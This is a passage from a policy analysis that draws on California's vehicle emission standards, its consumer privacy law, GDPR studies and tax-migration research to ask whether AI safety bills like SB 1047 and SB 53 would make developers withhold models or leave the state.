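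New York applied California's limits from the 1993 model year and Massachusetts from 1995, according to *States that have Adopted California's Vehicle Standards under Section 177* (2022), a table from the California Air Resources Board, the state's air quality regulator. California accounted for 11.0% of new car and light truck sales in the United States, and New York for 6.1%. By May 2025, 17 states and the District of Columbia had adopted at least some of the standards. Together with California, they made up 39.7% of new light-duty registrations and 25.4% of heavy-duty ones, the Congressional Research Service reported. Some states adopted only part of the standards. Pennsylvania, for instance, adopted the limits on pollutants but not the requirement to sell zero-emission cars.

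When more states adopt a rule, companies can also change what they sell in states that have not adopted it. Suppose, using hypothetical costs, that a carmaker sells 200,000 cars of one model a year, the equipment California requires costs $150 per car, and keeping a second version in production costs $20 million a year. If only California requires the equipment, the company sells 178,000 of the cars elsewhere. Equipping those would cost $26.7 million, so making two versions is cheaper. If states with 39.7% of the market require it, only 120,600 cars are left, and equipping them costs about $18.1 million, so the company saves money by building every car to the California standard. In this way, a rule that covers less than half the market can change the cars sold nationwide.

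The federal government often followed California by raising its own standards. In 1988 CARB required equipment that monitors a car's emission controls and warns the driver of faults, starting with 1994 models (*California Light-Duty Motor Vehicle Emission Control Timeline*, CARB, 2026). In 1990 Congress required it nationwide. An earlier appeals court decision, quoted in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *California v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2026), found that the first federal emission standards "were largely borrowed from California". Equitable Growth (2016), an economic policy think tank, likewise traced the national system to California's early attempts to control smog.

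A standard can spread to other states without making the country's cars much cleaner. Federal greenhouse gas limits applied to the average emissions of a carmaker's fleet, so a carmaker that sold cleaner cars in California could sell dirtier ones elsewhere and still comply. Many economists therefore expected California's greenhouse gas rules not to reduce national emissions. Resources for the Future's *Can State-Level Regulations Help Reduce National Emissions from Passenger Vehicles?* disputes this, arguing that California usually sets its rules first and so influences how strict the federal limits will be.

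### What carmakers predicted and did

Carmakers made predictions much like those about SB 1047. In a 2007 trial over Vermont's copy of California's greenhouse gas rule, they argued that they would have to stop selling many models in the state. The judge was not convinced that they couldn't comply.

Two oil industry trade associations went further in April 2009, when they opposed California's greenhouse gas waiver in a letter to the EPA. The letter, which the District of Columbia court quoted, warned of an "enormous regulatory burden" and said companies would "relocate U.S. manufacturing operations overseas". The associations were predicting that manufacturers in general would leave the country, not that carmakers would leave California. As with SB 1047, the boldest forecast of relocation came from people who would not have had to comply with the rule. Nobody can be certain that the forecast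 was wrong about a rule limited to California and the states that adopted its standards, because the federal government introduced comparable limits from the 2012 model year and California accepted compliance with those in place of its own.

Carmakers usually adapted their cars to California's standards. For decades, many built one version of a model for California and a "49-state" version for the rest of the country. Californians sometimes paid more or got an inferior version. In 1980, for instance, California buyers could get the Chevrolet Corvette only with a smaller engine than the one available in other states. Separate versions became less common from the early 2000s as federal standards caught up with California's.

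Some companies did withhold cars. When Mercedes-Benz introduced a new diesel saloon in late 2006, it sold the car in 45 states, leaving out California and four north-eastern states that followed California's emission limits. Mercedes withheld the car because of those limits, which is what Lofgren predicted would happen with AI models. But Americans bought few diesel cars, and Mercedes kept selling its petrol models in all five states. It gave up only a small part of its business there, much as Google did when it withheld face recognition from Illinois and Texas.

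Mercedes and Volkswagen brought diesels back to California for the 2009 model year, but their return is poor evidence that companies will find an honest way to meet a strict standard. A company that wants to stay in a market but finds compliance too expensive can also cheat. In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed its diesels to pass laboratory tests while emitting far more on the road. Mercedes's parent company agreed in 2020 to pay about $1.5 billion to settle allegations of similar cheating.

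California's most demanding rule fared worse. In 1990 the state ordered the seven largest carmakers to make 2% of their California sales emission-free from 1998, 5% from 2001 and 10% from 2003. Carmakers objected that batteries were too expensive and too weak, and in 1996 CARB dropped the quotas for the years before 2003. In return, the companies promised to put a limited number of electric cars on the road and sell cleaner petrol cars across the country. General Motors and others later sued over a revised version of the mandate. A federal judge blocked it in 2002, and CARB rewrote it the next year.

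This episode partly supports opponents of demanding laws. The industry could not, or would not, do what the state ordered, and the state backed down. But the companies kept selling cars in California while they lobbied and sued, and their promise of cleaner petrol cars spread part of California's policy to other states even as its electric car quotas collapsed.

Carmakers have since been divided over California's rules. In 2019 the EPA withdrew the state's waiver for greenhouse gas limits and zero-emission cars. Ford, Honda, BMW, Volkswagen and Volvo still agreed with California to keep cutting emissions, and applied the cuts to the cars they sold nationwide. The District of Columbia court noted that they had already invested in cleaner fleets and expected demand for electric cars to grow. General Motors, Toyota and Fiat Chrysler backed the federal government in court. The EPA restored the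 waiver in 2022.

Five carmakers had reasons to follow California's standards even when they might not have had to. They had already spent money on meeting them, and a new president could bring the rules back. AI developers that have already built safety testing into their work may think similarly, though they have had only a few years to build it in.

Vogel has also argued that strict environmental rules did not hold back the state as a whole. His *How Environmental Policies Can Promote Economic Growth* points out that California's economy grew faster than any other state's between 2013 and 2016. This is good evidence against the claim that strict rules must ruin an economy. It is much weaker evidence on whether the rules helped, or whether California would have grown faster without them, because the technology industry was booming in those years and car emission limits hardly affected it.

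### Congress cancels three waivers

California needs federal permission to set its own vehicle-emission standards, and in 2025 Congress used the Congressional Review Act to revoke some of that permission. The Act lets Congress cancel a federal agency's rule with a simple majority in the Senate, where most bills in practice need 60 votes. The agency may not then issue a substantially similar rule unless a new law authorises it.

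In February 2025 the EPA sent Congress the waivers for three Californian programmes. One would have ended sales of new petrol-only cars by 2035, another required manufacturers to sell a growing share of zero-emission trucks, and the third limited nitrogen oxides from heavy vehicles. The Government Accountability Office, which advises Congress on the Congressional Review Act, concluded that the waivers were not rules, so the act did not cover them. The Senate's parliamentarian agreed. The Republican majority still passed three resolutions revoking the waivers, and President Trump signed them on 12 June 2025.

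California and ten other states sued the same day. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *California v. United States*, they argue that the EPA relabelled the waivers as rules to give Congress a pretext, and that the resolutions violate the separation of powers and the rights of states. The federal side relies heavily on a clause in the act that bars courts from reviewing actions taken under it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* adds that the Constitution lets each chamber set its own procedures.

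At a hearing on the government's motion to dismiss the suit, the judge said the case would probably continue after he ruled on the motion, California Insider's *Federal Judge Grapples With California Emissions Standards Repealed by Congress* reported. In July 2026 the Ninth Circuit held that groups representing carmakers and car dealers had a right to join the case. The states' challenge was still pending in early November.

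In June 2026 the EPA tried the same method again, submitting four waivers, including the 2009 one for greenhouse gases and one for lawn and garden equipment (Aber, Freedhoff and colleagues, 2026, *EPA Sends 4 More California Vehicle Emission Waivers to Congress*). On 2 September Judge Beryl Howell, of the federal court in Washington, ordered the agency to restore the earlier situation while California's lawsuit continued. "The EPA cannot say one thing to Congress" while ignoring the consequences elsewhere, she wrote (Shepardson, 2026, *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules*).

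The Senate was expected to vote on these waivers in September but did not, and officials said it had effectively run out of time. On 4 November senior Republican senators asked an appeals court to overturn Howell's ruling, according to Shepardson's *Republicans ask appeals court to overturn California EPA waiver ruling* (2026). The administration has also opposed the standards in other ways. In February 2026 the EPA repealed the federal greenhouse gas limits for vehicles, and in March the Justice Department sued to stop one of California's older clean car programmes, arguing that federal fuel economy law overrides it.

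Shepardson reported that Toyota, General Motors and other carmakers had lobbied for relief from California's rules before the 2025 vote. Four truck manufacturers later sued California, arguing that Congress had taken away the state's power to enforce the truck rules. These companies objected to the standards but kept selling in the state. They sought relief in Washington and in the courts, where winning would free them from the rules without losing them any customers. AI developers that dislike a state law can also lobby in Washington or sue.

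### Where AI differs from cars

The history of cars is mainly evidence about whether companies will withhold products, and offers little about whether they will relocate. The large carmakers had their headquarters in Michigan, Japan and Europe and built most of their cars outside California, so their decision to keep selling there doesn't show whether they would have kept offices and laboratories there. The main exception, Tesla, grew up in California and profited from the rules because it could sell its surplus zero-emission credits to competitors. Wiener could fairly cite this record of failed predictions of disaster, but he cannot infer from it whether a company based in San Francisco would keep its researchers there.

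A carmaker could not avoid California's standards by relocating, because they applied to cars sold in the state. SB 1047's duties before training did not depend on a sale, so a developer might have avoided them by moving to Texas. The flight argument therefore has a basis for AI that it lacked for cars. A legislature could remove this incentive to move by making the same safety work a condition of sale, as California does with compliance with its emission standards.

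Cars are also easier to adapt for a single state than AI models are. A carmaker can install extra equipment only on the cars it sells in California. A developer trains a large model and does most of the safety testing once, so it would save little by withholding the model from Californians. In the earlier example, each car sold elsewhere needed $150 of extra equipment, but the equivalent expense for each additional user of a model is almost nothing. This counts against the prediction that developers would withhold models, and it is the strongest reason to expect safety practices required by California to reach users everywhere.

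A much harsher law could have the opposite effect. If a state required a change that made the whole model less useful, or delayed it for a year, a developer might be unable to confine the damage to that state. Chevrolet could sell Californians a Corvette with a smaller engine and keep the bigger one for everybody else. A developer that had to retrain its model would need to choose between giving all its customers the worse version, paying to maintain two models, and withdrawing from California. Withdrawal then becomes more attractive, as Bradford's conditions would suggest, unless the Californian market is worth more than the harm to the rest of the business. But some safety measures don't require retraining, such as adding filters or switching off individual features for users in one place.

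California can check cars at a dealer or registration office, but its residents reach AI models over the internet, so some would get around a block. That makes withholding a model from the state less appealing to a developer than withholding cars was to Mercedes. It also makes it harder for California to keep out models whose foreign developers ignore its law. Companies in the state can fairly complain about this, but it doesn't give them a reason to move to another state.

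California's vehicle rules were more secure for half a century because Congress had expressly permitted them, so carmakers could not easily argue that they interfered with interstate commerce. AI developers can still raise that objection to a state law, though it is weaker than it used to be. They also have no equivalent of Section 177 to protect them from a patchwork, since a second state does not have to copy California's AI law word for word. If states adopt conflicting requirements, complying with each one costs more, and developers have more reason to abandon a particular state.

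AI laws do not need a waiver, so the EPA's method of sending old waivers to Congress would not work against them. Congress would have to pass an ordinary law to override SB 53, and most such laws need 60 votes in the Senate. Federal relief is therefore harder to get than it was for Toyota and General Motors, which slightly strengthens the case for leaving.

California also had far more experience with cars than it has with AI. CARB has its own laboratory and has spent decades learning how to test vehicles, and its measurements helped expose Volkswagen's cheating. A carmaker knows years in advance how many grams of each pollutant a car may emit per mile, and can usually find out whether the car will pass before launching it. SB 1047's "reasonable care" standard offered no such certainty, so the carmakers' willingness to stay is weaker evidence about SB 1047 than about a law with clear technical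 limits. SB 53 is closer to the vehicle rules in this one respect, but publishing a document costs far less than redesigning an engine.

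## California privacy law and the firms it covered

Most carmakers had their headquarters outside California, so their history is weak evidence of whether strict rules drive out companies based there. The state's privacy law is a closer test, because it applied to Google, Facebook and much of the rest of Silicon Valley. The Legislature passed the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) in June 2018, and it took effect on 1 January 2020. It lets Californians find out what personal information a company holds about them, have it deleted, and stop the company from selling it. Wiener told Lofgren that people had predicted an exodus over this law too, and had been wrong.

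He was right that no exodus followed, but opponents of the privacy law had talked mainly about costs, lawsuits and lost services. Their clearest prediction that firms would leave was about a ballot measure that never went to a vote.

### What opponents predicted

The CCPA began as a ballot initiative funded by Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco property developer. Google, Verizon, Comcast and other companies paid for the campaign against it. *CA Consumer Privacy Act* (Powers, 2018) quotes the campaign's co-chair, Andrea Deveau of the technology trade association TechNet, as saying the measure would "stifle innovation and send companies to competing states and countries". Her prediction that companies would leave was as clear as any in the letters about SB 1047.

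Other opponents were less specific. In April 2018 Peter Leroe-Munoz of the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, a business association, called the initiative "a direct threat to California's technology leadership", according to IVN's *Silicon Valley, Health Insurers Say Privacy Measure a "Direct Threat To California"* (2018). He said the measure threatened the state's 1.7 million technology workers, but did not say they would leave.

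Deveau had changed her emphasis by May, when Mactaggart's campaign submitted its signatures. In a joint statement with Robert Callahan of the Internet Association and Allan Zaremberg of the Chamber of Commerce, she warned of "cutting off Californians from convenient services" and of a flood of lawsuits (Committee to Protect California Jobs, 2018). She predicted that companies would withhold services, but did not repeat her claim that they would move. Mactaggart replied that companies would keep selling to Californians, just as carmakers coped with different rules in different states (Bollag, 2018).

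The Legislature then passed the CCPA unanimously on 28 June, in a deal that required Mactaggart to withdraw the initiative. He said the new law "does everything the initiative would have done", Capitol Weekly reported. If he was right, the law was a fair test of Deveau's forecast. But the act was more lenient than the initiative on lawsuits, one of the companies' main complaints. It let individuals sue only over data breaches, and its original version let the Attorney General block those suits.

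Opposition continued after the act passed, but few opponents said companies would leave. Retailers warned that a ban on treating customers differently for using their privacy rights could end loyalty schemes (NRF, *Retailers ask California to preserve customer loyalty programs*). An article in California Globe predicted that the law would erode the state's lead in technology, and noted that business groups had feared it would drive some companies out of business. When state lawyers asked for broader rights to sue, Sarah Boot of the California Chamber of Commerce predicted "a class-action bonanza" (*California Business Groups Warn Lawmakers About Untenable Privacy Law*). In 2020 Mactaggart sponsored a second initiative to strengthen the act, and the small-business association NFIB objected that the new costs would discourage hiring.

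Wiener's comparison therefore fits Deveau's first statement but fits the rest only loosely. Most of these opponents expected companies to spend more, get sued more, offer less or close, all of which could have happened to a company that stayed in California.

### Whom the act covered

Moving out of California would have done almost nothing for a company that disliked the CCPA. The California Legislature's *Bill Text* for the 2018 act applies to a for-profit company that "does business in the State of California", decides how and why to use consumers' personal information, and passes at least one of these thresholds:

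- annual revenue above $25 million
- personal information from 50,000 or more consumers, households or devices a year, whether the company buys, receives, sells or shares it for commercial purposes
- at least half of its annual revenue from selling personal information

The law defines a "consumer" as a resident of California. It applies regardless of where a company has its headquarters, staff or servers, so a retailer in Reno with many Californian customers has the same duties as one in San Francisco. SB 1047 had no such definition, which left room for argument about whether a developer could avoid the bill's requirements by leaving the state.

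The act does not define "doing business". BCLP's *Avoiding the California Consumer Privacy Act Litigation Tsunami*, a law firm's guide, advised that a company could qualify without a physical presence in the state, for example through repeated online sales. A passive website probably would not be enough by itself.

The act exempts the collection or sale of personal information when "every aspect of that commercial conduct takes place wholly outside of California". To qualify, a company must have collected the information while the consumer was outside the state, and no part of the sale may take place in California. The Legislature also barred companies from storing information on a Californian's phone while its owner is in the state and collecting it once the owner has crossed into Nevada. If a company splits up a transaction to avoid the act, courts must disregard the intermediate steps.

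These provisions weaken the precedent as evidence about relocation. Companies could not escape the CCPA by moving, so their decision to stay does not show that they would have stayed if moving had exempted them. By contrast, a developer might have partly escaped SB 1047's pre-training duties by moving.

Withholding is different, because a company could have ended most of its duties by giving up its Californian customers. Its potential liability gave it some reason to consider this. The Attorney General could seek up to $7,500 for each intentional violation, although a company had 30 days to correct a problem first. After a data breach caused by poor security, consumers could claim between $100 and $750 each without proving a loss. A breach affecting a million Californians could therefore cost between $100 million and $750 million.

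### The $55 billion estimate

The most widely quoted figure about the CCPA comes from an assessment that the Attorney General commissioned before issuing detailed regulations. Roland-Holst, Evans and colleagues (2019), in *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment*, estimated that initial compliance would cost about $55 billion, or 1.8% of California's economic output in 2018. They called this a "back of the envelope" figure. They assumed that 75% of California businesses would have to comply, then multiplied the number of firms in each size group by an assumed cost per firm.

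| Employees | Assumed initial cost per firm |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 | $50,000 |
| 20 to 100 | $100,000 |
| 100 to 500 | $450,000 |
| More than 500 | $2 million |

The costs came from a survey by TrustArc, a company that sells privacy compliance services, which covered only firms with at least 500 employees. Roland-Holst and colleagues acknowledged that they might be overestimating the cost for smaller firms and called the result an upper bound. California's 9,858 firms with 500 or more employees would account for at most about $20 billion of the total, so at least $35 billion came from smaller firms, which the survey had not covered.

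Even the $2 million for large firms looks high. In the survey, 61% of respondents expected to spend less than $500,000, and only 4% expected to spend more than $5 million. If everyone else expected to spend the midpoint of their bracket, that 4% would have to expect to spend an average of about $32 million for the overall average to reach $2 million.

The number of firms covered was also uncertain. The assessment estimated that 15,643 Californian businesses passed the revenue threshold, but it had no good data on the other two thresholds. A small company could reach 50,000 consumers or devices a year with only 137 a day, so several hundred thousand firms might have been covered. If only the firms above the revenue threshold had to comply, the total would be about $22 billion under the same cost assumptions.

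On the other hand, the estimate left out companies based elsewhere that served Californians, and it covered only the initial cost. The same team separately estimated that the Attorney General's regulations would add between $467 million and $16.5 billion over a decade. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Comments on the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA)* argued that the true costs were higher than these estimates and far exceeded the benefits.

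The California Department of Finance (2019) broadly accepted the method but described the cost as "up to $55 billion". It said the effect on large firms might be smaller because many already had to follow European data rules. In TrustArc's survey, 83% of the companies subject to the GDPR expected to reuse some of their GDPR compliance work in California. Part of their share of the $55 billion was therefore for work they had to do for Europe whether or not they stayed in California.

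The qualifications soon disappeared from the debate. NFIB's leaflet against the 2020 initiative put the cost at "roughly $55 billion", with about $50,000 for each small business owner, although the assessment had offered the $50,000 as a cautious assumption. TechNet said the assessment showed the potential for "a significant negative impact on the California economy". It also stressed that small businesses and start-ups would probably bear disproportionate costs, a finding the assessment supports better than the headline total.

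Roland-Holst and colleagues did not expect the law to put Californian companies at much of a disadvantage. They reasoned that a small local firm seldom competes with firms in other states, and that a large outside competitor would usually have Californian customers and so be covered too. This argument works only because the law applies according to where a firm's customers are, unlike SB 1047's duties before training.

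Later estimates are also forecasts rather than records of what companies spent. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank critical of state privacy laws, put the annual cost of California's rules at $78 billion, including $32 billion outside the state, in *The Looming Cost of a Patchwork of State Privacy Laws* (2022). In 2024 the state's new privacy regulator assessed proposed rules on cybersecurity audits, risk assessments and automated decisions (California Privacy Protection Agency, 2024). The agency expected direct costs of $3.5 billion in the first full year and an average of $1.08 billion a year over ten years, according to CalChamber's *Proposed Privacy Regulations Will Hurt Business, Consumers* (2024). CalChamber objected that the agency had understated the costs and overstated the savings, and it predicted fewer jobs and less tax revenue.

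The agency finalized a revised version of those rules in September 2025. Companies that use automated systems for significant decisions about people must comply from January 2027, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025). Within seven years, a law that began with disclosure, deletion and opt-outs had added requirements for audits and risk assessments. An AI developer deciding whether to stay in California could reasonably worry that its duties under SB 53 will expand in the same way.

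### How companies responded

Companies prepared to comply. In the TrustArc survey, 84% of respondents had started work on the CCPA by 2019, and 56% had begun carrying out their plans. *New California law giving consumers control over their data sets off a scramble* (Roberts, 2019) said the law could "play havoc with the online economy" because so many companies relied on targeted advertising.

Some companies extended the new rights beyond California. Microsoft announced in November 2019 that it would honour the law's core rights for all its customers in the United States. Mozilla let Firefox users worldwide ask it to delete the data that the browser had sent back about its performance and use. Neither company depended on selling personal information, so extending these rights cost them less than it would have cost a data broker.

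Other companies limited their changes to Californians. At the end of 2019 Reuters reported that Walmart would add "Do Not Sell My Info" links and store signs for its Californian shoppers, while Home Depot would let customers across the country see the data it held about them. In July 2020 Facebook introduced Limited Data Use, a setting that restricted how it could use information other businesses sent it, but only if it was about people in California.

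The act made this kind of separation easy. A company could leave the required links off its general homepage if it maintained a separate one for Californians and took reasonable steps to direct them there. Extending the rights to customers in other states could also be expensive. Roland-Holst and colleagues estimated that targeted advertising brought in $266 for each American mobile user in 2018. A company that offered an opt-out nationwide risked losing some, though not all, of its advertising revenue from each customer who used it. Roland-Holst and colleagues had expected companies to find it easier to follow California's rules everywhere, but many did not.

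A developer does most of an AI model's safety testing once for all its users, so Microsoft's decision is a better guide than Facebook's to how far SB 53's practices would spread. Facebook's decision still shows that a large company can treat Californians differently when doing so saves money.

No major technology company shut Californians out because of the CCPA. Google, Facebook and Apple kept their headquarters in the state and continued to offer their main services there. Companies do sometimes block users over privacy laws. When the GDPR took effect in May 2018, the Los Angeles Times and the Chicago Tribune blocked European readers, who brought them little revenue. Small websites may have blocked Californians or ignored the CCPA without anyone noticing.

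Oracle, which had a large business in consumer data, moved its headquarters from Redwood City to Austin in December 2020, near the end of the act's first year. The company attributed the move to a more flexible policy on where its employees worked. Privacy law is an unlikely motive because Oracle still did business in California and so remained subject to the act.

### The weaker model that other states chose

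California's law encouraged other states to act, but most of them did not copy it. By August 2019, legislators in nine states had introduced bills that followed all or part of the CCPA. Virginia passed the second comprehensive state privacy law in 2021, modeling it on an unsuccessful Washington state bill instead of the CCPA. By the end of 2025, 19 states, including California, had such laws, and most had started from Virginia's version.

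Virginia gives residents similar rights to see and delete their data and to refuse its sale. But it counts only an exchange for money as a sale, whereas California includes any "other valuable consideration", such as a swap of data for advertising services. Virginians cannot sue under the act, even after a data breach, and the state has no separate privacy agency. Virginia is stricter about sensitive information, such as a medical diagnosis. It requires companies to get consent before they process it, while California generally lets them do so until the consumer objects.

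Lobbying helps explain why Virginia's approach prevailed. Issue One (2026), a group that campaigns to reduce the influence of money in politics, examined lobbying disclosures, hearing testimony and bills in Washington, Virginia, Connecticut, Montana, Alaska, Utah and Maine. It found that technology companies and their trade groups supplied ready-made bill language and supported competing bills when stronger proposals appeared. Short legislative sessions and small staffs made these states easier to influence than Congress or California. Issue One wants stricter laws, so calling a law "weak" is partly its own judgement, but the tactics it describes are observable.

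Companies that disliked the CCPA could not easily get it repealed, but they could make sure that the next state's law required less, which was far cheaper than leaving California. AI developers have the same option. Carmakers did not, because any state that adopted California's emission standards had to copy them exactly.

The result also modestly supports the flight argument. California remained somewhat isolated as the strictest state, so companies had more lenient places to go. They still stayed, though moving would not have freed them from the law.

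### Investment and apps after the GDPR

Large companies stayed, but that cannot show whether the privacy law discouraged new ones. The best evidence on that question comes from Europe, where economists studied what happened to venture investment and mobile apps after the GDPR took effect.

*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (2018), by Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman, compared venture deals for technology start-ups in the EU and the United States before and after the GDPR took effect, using data from July 2017 to September 2018. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that investment in the two places would have followed parallel paths without the law. Relative to American start-ups, the number of weekly deals in the EU fell by 17.6%, and the amount raised in an average deal fell by 39.6%. The version published in 2021 found a sharper effect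 on newer ventures and on those that relied on data or sold to consumers, as one would expect if the GDPR was responsible.

The original study covered only about four months after the GDPR took effect, when investors were most uncertain about enforcement, and some deals may have been delayed rather than cancelled. Comparing Europe with the United States can also exaggerate the loss. If an investor puts $10 million into a company in Boston instead of one in Berlin, European investment falls by $10 million and American investment rises by $10 million, so the gap between them widens by $20 million even though Europe lost only $10 million.

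No company moves in that example. The Boston start-up was already in Boston, and the Berlin one either stays in Berlin with less money or never starts. The venture capitalists predicted this kind of loss for California under SB 1047, and it would not appear in a list of corporate relocations.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), by Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel, is the source of the earlier figure about the Google Play Store. It tracked 4.1 million apps from 2016 to 2019 and concluded that the GDPR had led about a third of available apps to exit. The number of new apps launched fell by half in the quarters after the law took effect.

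The fall in launches may matter more than the exits. Many apps in the store had hardly any users, so their disappearance affected few people. But developers can't tell in advance which apps will become popular, and if they launch half as many, some of the missing ones would have been successes. Janssen and colleagues used an economic model of this process to estimate that in the long run the GDPR would reduce both app use and consumers' benefit from apps by about a third. The estimate of consumer benefit excludes the value of the privacy that users gained.

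Unlike the investment study, the app study had no large unaffected group for comparison, because the GDPR applied to any app offered to Europeans, wherever its developer worked. Its estimates depend mostly on changes over time, and Google was also tightening its Play Store rules in those years. Some of the apps would have disappeared anyway, but new launches fell by half, a drop so large that the law probably caused a good part of it.

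Large companies may even have benefited. Layton, a critic of both the GDPR and the CCPA, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that Google, Facebook and Amazon had increased their market share in the EU since the GDPR took effect, partly because they could afford compliance more easily. Roland-Holst and colleagues reported that smaller European firms had struggled while the largest adjusted quickly. If that is right, one would expect Google and Facebook to stay in California, as they have, under a law that hurt their smaller competitors.

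The European results do not transfer directly to the CCPA. The GDPR requires a legal basis for every use of personal data and allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide revenue, whereas the CCPA mostly lets companies use data until someone objects and exempts many small firms. Any effect on investment in California was probably smaller, though there is no good reason to assume it was zero.

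The findings of these studies apply even less well to frontier AI. The start-ups and app developers they covered were mostly small and had to comply with the GDPR themselves. A start-up that builds an app on someone else's AI model would have had no duties under SB 1047 and has none under SB 53, though it could still suffer if investors expected the rules to cover it later.

The CCPA's effect on start-ups is difficult to measure because the pandemic reached California within weeks of the act taking effect and disrupted both technology spending and venture investment. Comparing California with other states would not solve the problem, because a start-up in Texas with enough Californian customers also had to comply. If the act made data-dependent start-ups less attractive to investors everywhere, California's share of national investment could have stayed the same while the total fell. A stable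 share is good evidence that companies did not flee to other states, but it cannot rule out a loss shared by all states.

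## What makes technology firms and their staff move

Carmakers could not escape California's emission standards by moving, nor could companies escape its privacy law, so their decision to stay is weak evidence of what a company would do if moving did help. Taxes offer a better test because people and companies can avoid many of them by leaving the state, and economists have measured how scientists and companies respond. People and companies do move because of taxes, though usually in small numbers. Silicon Valley also gives them strong reasons to stay.

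### Why technology companies cluster

Housing, offices and engineers cost more in the San Francisco Bay Area than almost anywhere else in the United States, so companies there must be getting something in return. Economists usually explain this with an idea that goes back to Alfred Marshall in 1890, that companies in the same industry benefit from being near one another. They share a pool of workers, so an AI developer can hire someone who has run a very large training job from a competitor across town, and the engineer can change jobs without moving house. Specialised investors, lawyers and suppliers set up nearby because they have many customers there. Ideas also spread when people in the same field meet often.

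In *Regional Advantage* (1994), the Berkeley professor AnnaLee Saxenian compared Silicon Valley with the technology corridor around Boston and attributed the valley's lead largely to engineers who changed jobs often and shared what they knew. The legal scholar Ronald Gilson later argued that the law was one cause. California refuses to enforce most non-compete agreements, which stop employees from joining a rival, whereas Massachusetts enforced them. If Gilson was right, the region became more valuable to employers partly because of a rule that many of them would have preferred to avoid.

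In *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors* (2021), the economist Enrico Moretti used American patents from 1971 to 2007 to compare the output of the same inventors when the local cluster in their field was larger or smaller. He estimated that doubling the size of the cluster raised the number of patents an inventor produced in a year by nearly 5%. Ten cities accounted for 70% of inventors in computer science.

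Moretti also studied Rochester, New York, where digital photography ruined Kodak, the main technology employer, after 1996. The city's technology cluster shrank by about half. By 2007 the output of inventors who had never depended on Kodak or photography had fallen by about 21% relative to that of inventors in other cities. That is several times what the general estimate predicts, so Rochester's wider decline probably explains part of the fall.

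At Moretti's general rate, an inventor who moved to a cluster a tenth of the size would produce about 14% fewer patents. If a developer spent $1 billion a year on researchers and lost 14% of their output, it would lose work worth $140 million, seven times the $20 million compliance cost assumed in the earlier example. The comparison is rough because patents are a poor measure of AI research, much of which companies keep secret, and the data end before video calls made distance less of an obstacle. A large developer would also bring hundreds of researchers with it, so its staff would be less isolated than a lone inventor.

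Saxenian applied this kind of reasoning to SB 1047 and supported the bill in an opinion piece for The Information. Gandhi's *Setting the Record Straight*, a reply from one of the bill's sponsors to its congressional critics, quotes Saxenian's view that "the Silicon Valley ecosystem isn't going away because of reasonable regulation" with "a small burden of compliance". Opponents disputed that the burden would be small, so Saxenian's judgement applies better to SB 53 than to a law whose burden might turn out to be large.

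Rochester is also a warning for supporters of regulation. Each company in a cluster stays partly because the others do. A single developer that moved to Austin would lose most of the cluster's benefits, but several large ones moving together would take some of those benefits with them and give the remaining companies less reason to stay. A cluster can therefore absorb many small costs without visible harm and still decline quickly after a large one. Nobody knows how large a cost would cause such a decline in Silicon Valley.

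### Star scientists and state taxes

Patents also provide some of the best evidence that skilled people respond to state policy. Moretti and Wilson (2017), in *The Effect of State Taxes on the Geographical Location of Top Earners*, followed "star scientists", the 5% of inventors with the most patents, from 1977 to 2010. For each pair of states, they compared changes in the tax gap with changes in the number of scientists moving from one to the other, so permanent differences between states, such as California's weather or universities, could not explain the results.

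When after-tax income in one state rose by 1% relative to another, the net flow of star scientists towards it eventually rose by 1.8%. The number living in the state grew by about 0.4% a year until relative taxes changed again. New York cut its top income tax rate from 7.5% to 6.85% in 2006. The estimates imply that this gained the state about three star scientists a year, or 30 over ten years, equal to 2.6% of its total.

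These effects are real but gradual. California had relatively high taxes throughout the period and still attracted scientists. Moretti and Wilson found only a limited relationship between a state's tax level and the number of scientists living there. A tax change influences the minority of people who were already close to moving.

Corporate taxes had a similar effect on scientists in private companies and none on those in universities or government. The effect also depended on how a state taxed companies that operated in several states. Suppose a company makes $1 billion in profit, with 60% of its payroll and 12% of its sales in California. If California set its share of the profit by payroll alone, it would tax $600 million, and the company could reduce that to zero by moving all its California staff out of the state. If California used sales alone, it would tax $120 million wherever the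 staff worked.

Moretti and Wilson found that corporate taxes had no effect on scientists' moves in states that used only a company's in-state sales to determine how much of its profit to tax. California has taxed most multistate companies this way since 2013. A software company in San Francisco therefore cannot reduce its California corporate tax by moving its researchers to Texas, although the researchers themselves would pay less income tax there.

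### Headquarters that moved and jobs that stayed

Tesla, Oracle and Chevron have moved their headquarters from California to Texas. Bohn, Neumark and colleagues (2025), in *Are Company Headquarters Leaving California?*, used data on all business establishments to find out how typical such moves were. Between 2011 and 2021, the state lost a net 789 headquarters to other states, 1.9% of its total. The moves took about 77,600 jobs, 3.7% of all headquarters jobs. Over the same period, 12,700 headquarters closed, 16 times the net loss from relocation, and 7,250 opened.

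The trend was more worrying than the total. About 150 headquarters left California in 2011 and almost 140 arrived, whereas in 2021 more than 200 left and fewer than 70 arrived. The fall in arrivals mattered at least as much as the rise in departures, but companies that decide against moving there seldom make the news.

Companies that left tended to choose states with lower taxes and less regulation. By widely used measures, California's tax and regulatory burden had hardly changed, but most other states had reduced theirs. This supports the opponents' general point that companies compare states. Vranich and Ohanian (2021), in *Why Company Headquarters Are Leaving California in Unprecedented Numbers*, reported that departures had more than doubled in 2021 and blamed taxes, regulation, and the costs of labour, energy and lawsuits. Their explanation is plausible, but it includes so many causes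 that it is hard to tell how much regulation contributed, let alone how much a single safety law would.

A headquarters can also move without most of the company. Bohn and colleagues counted a relocation whenever a headquarters changed state, according to the technical appendix to their 2025 study for the Public Policy Institute of California (PPIC). They found that companies that moved their headquarters kept other branches in California, and that these did not shrink compared with the branches of companies that stayed. When Yamaha announced a move to Georgia, Neumark still saw only a modest increase in departures, according to UC Irvine's *Yamaha HQ leaving California for Georgia* (2026).

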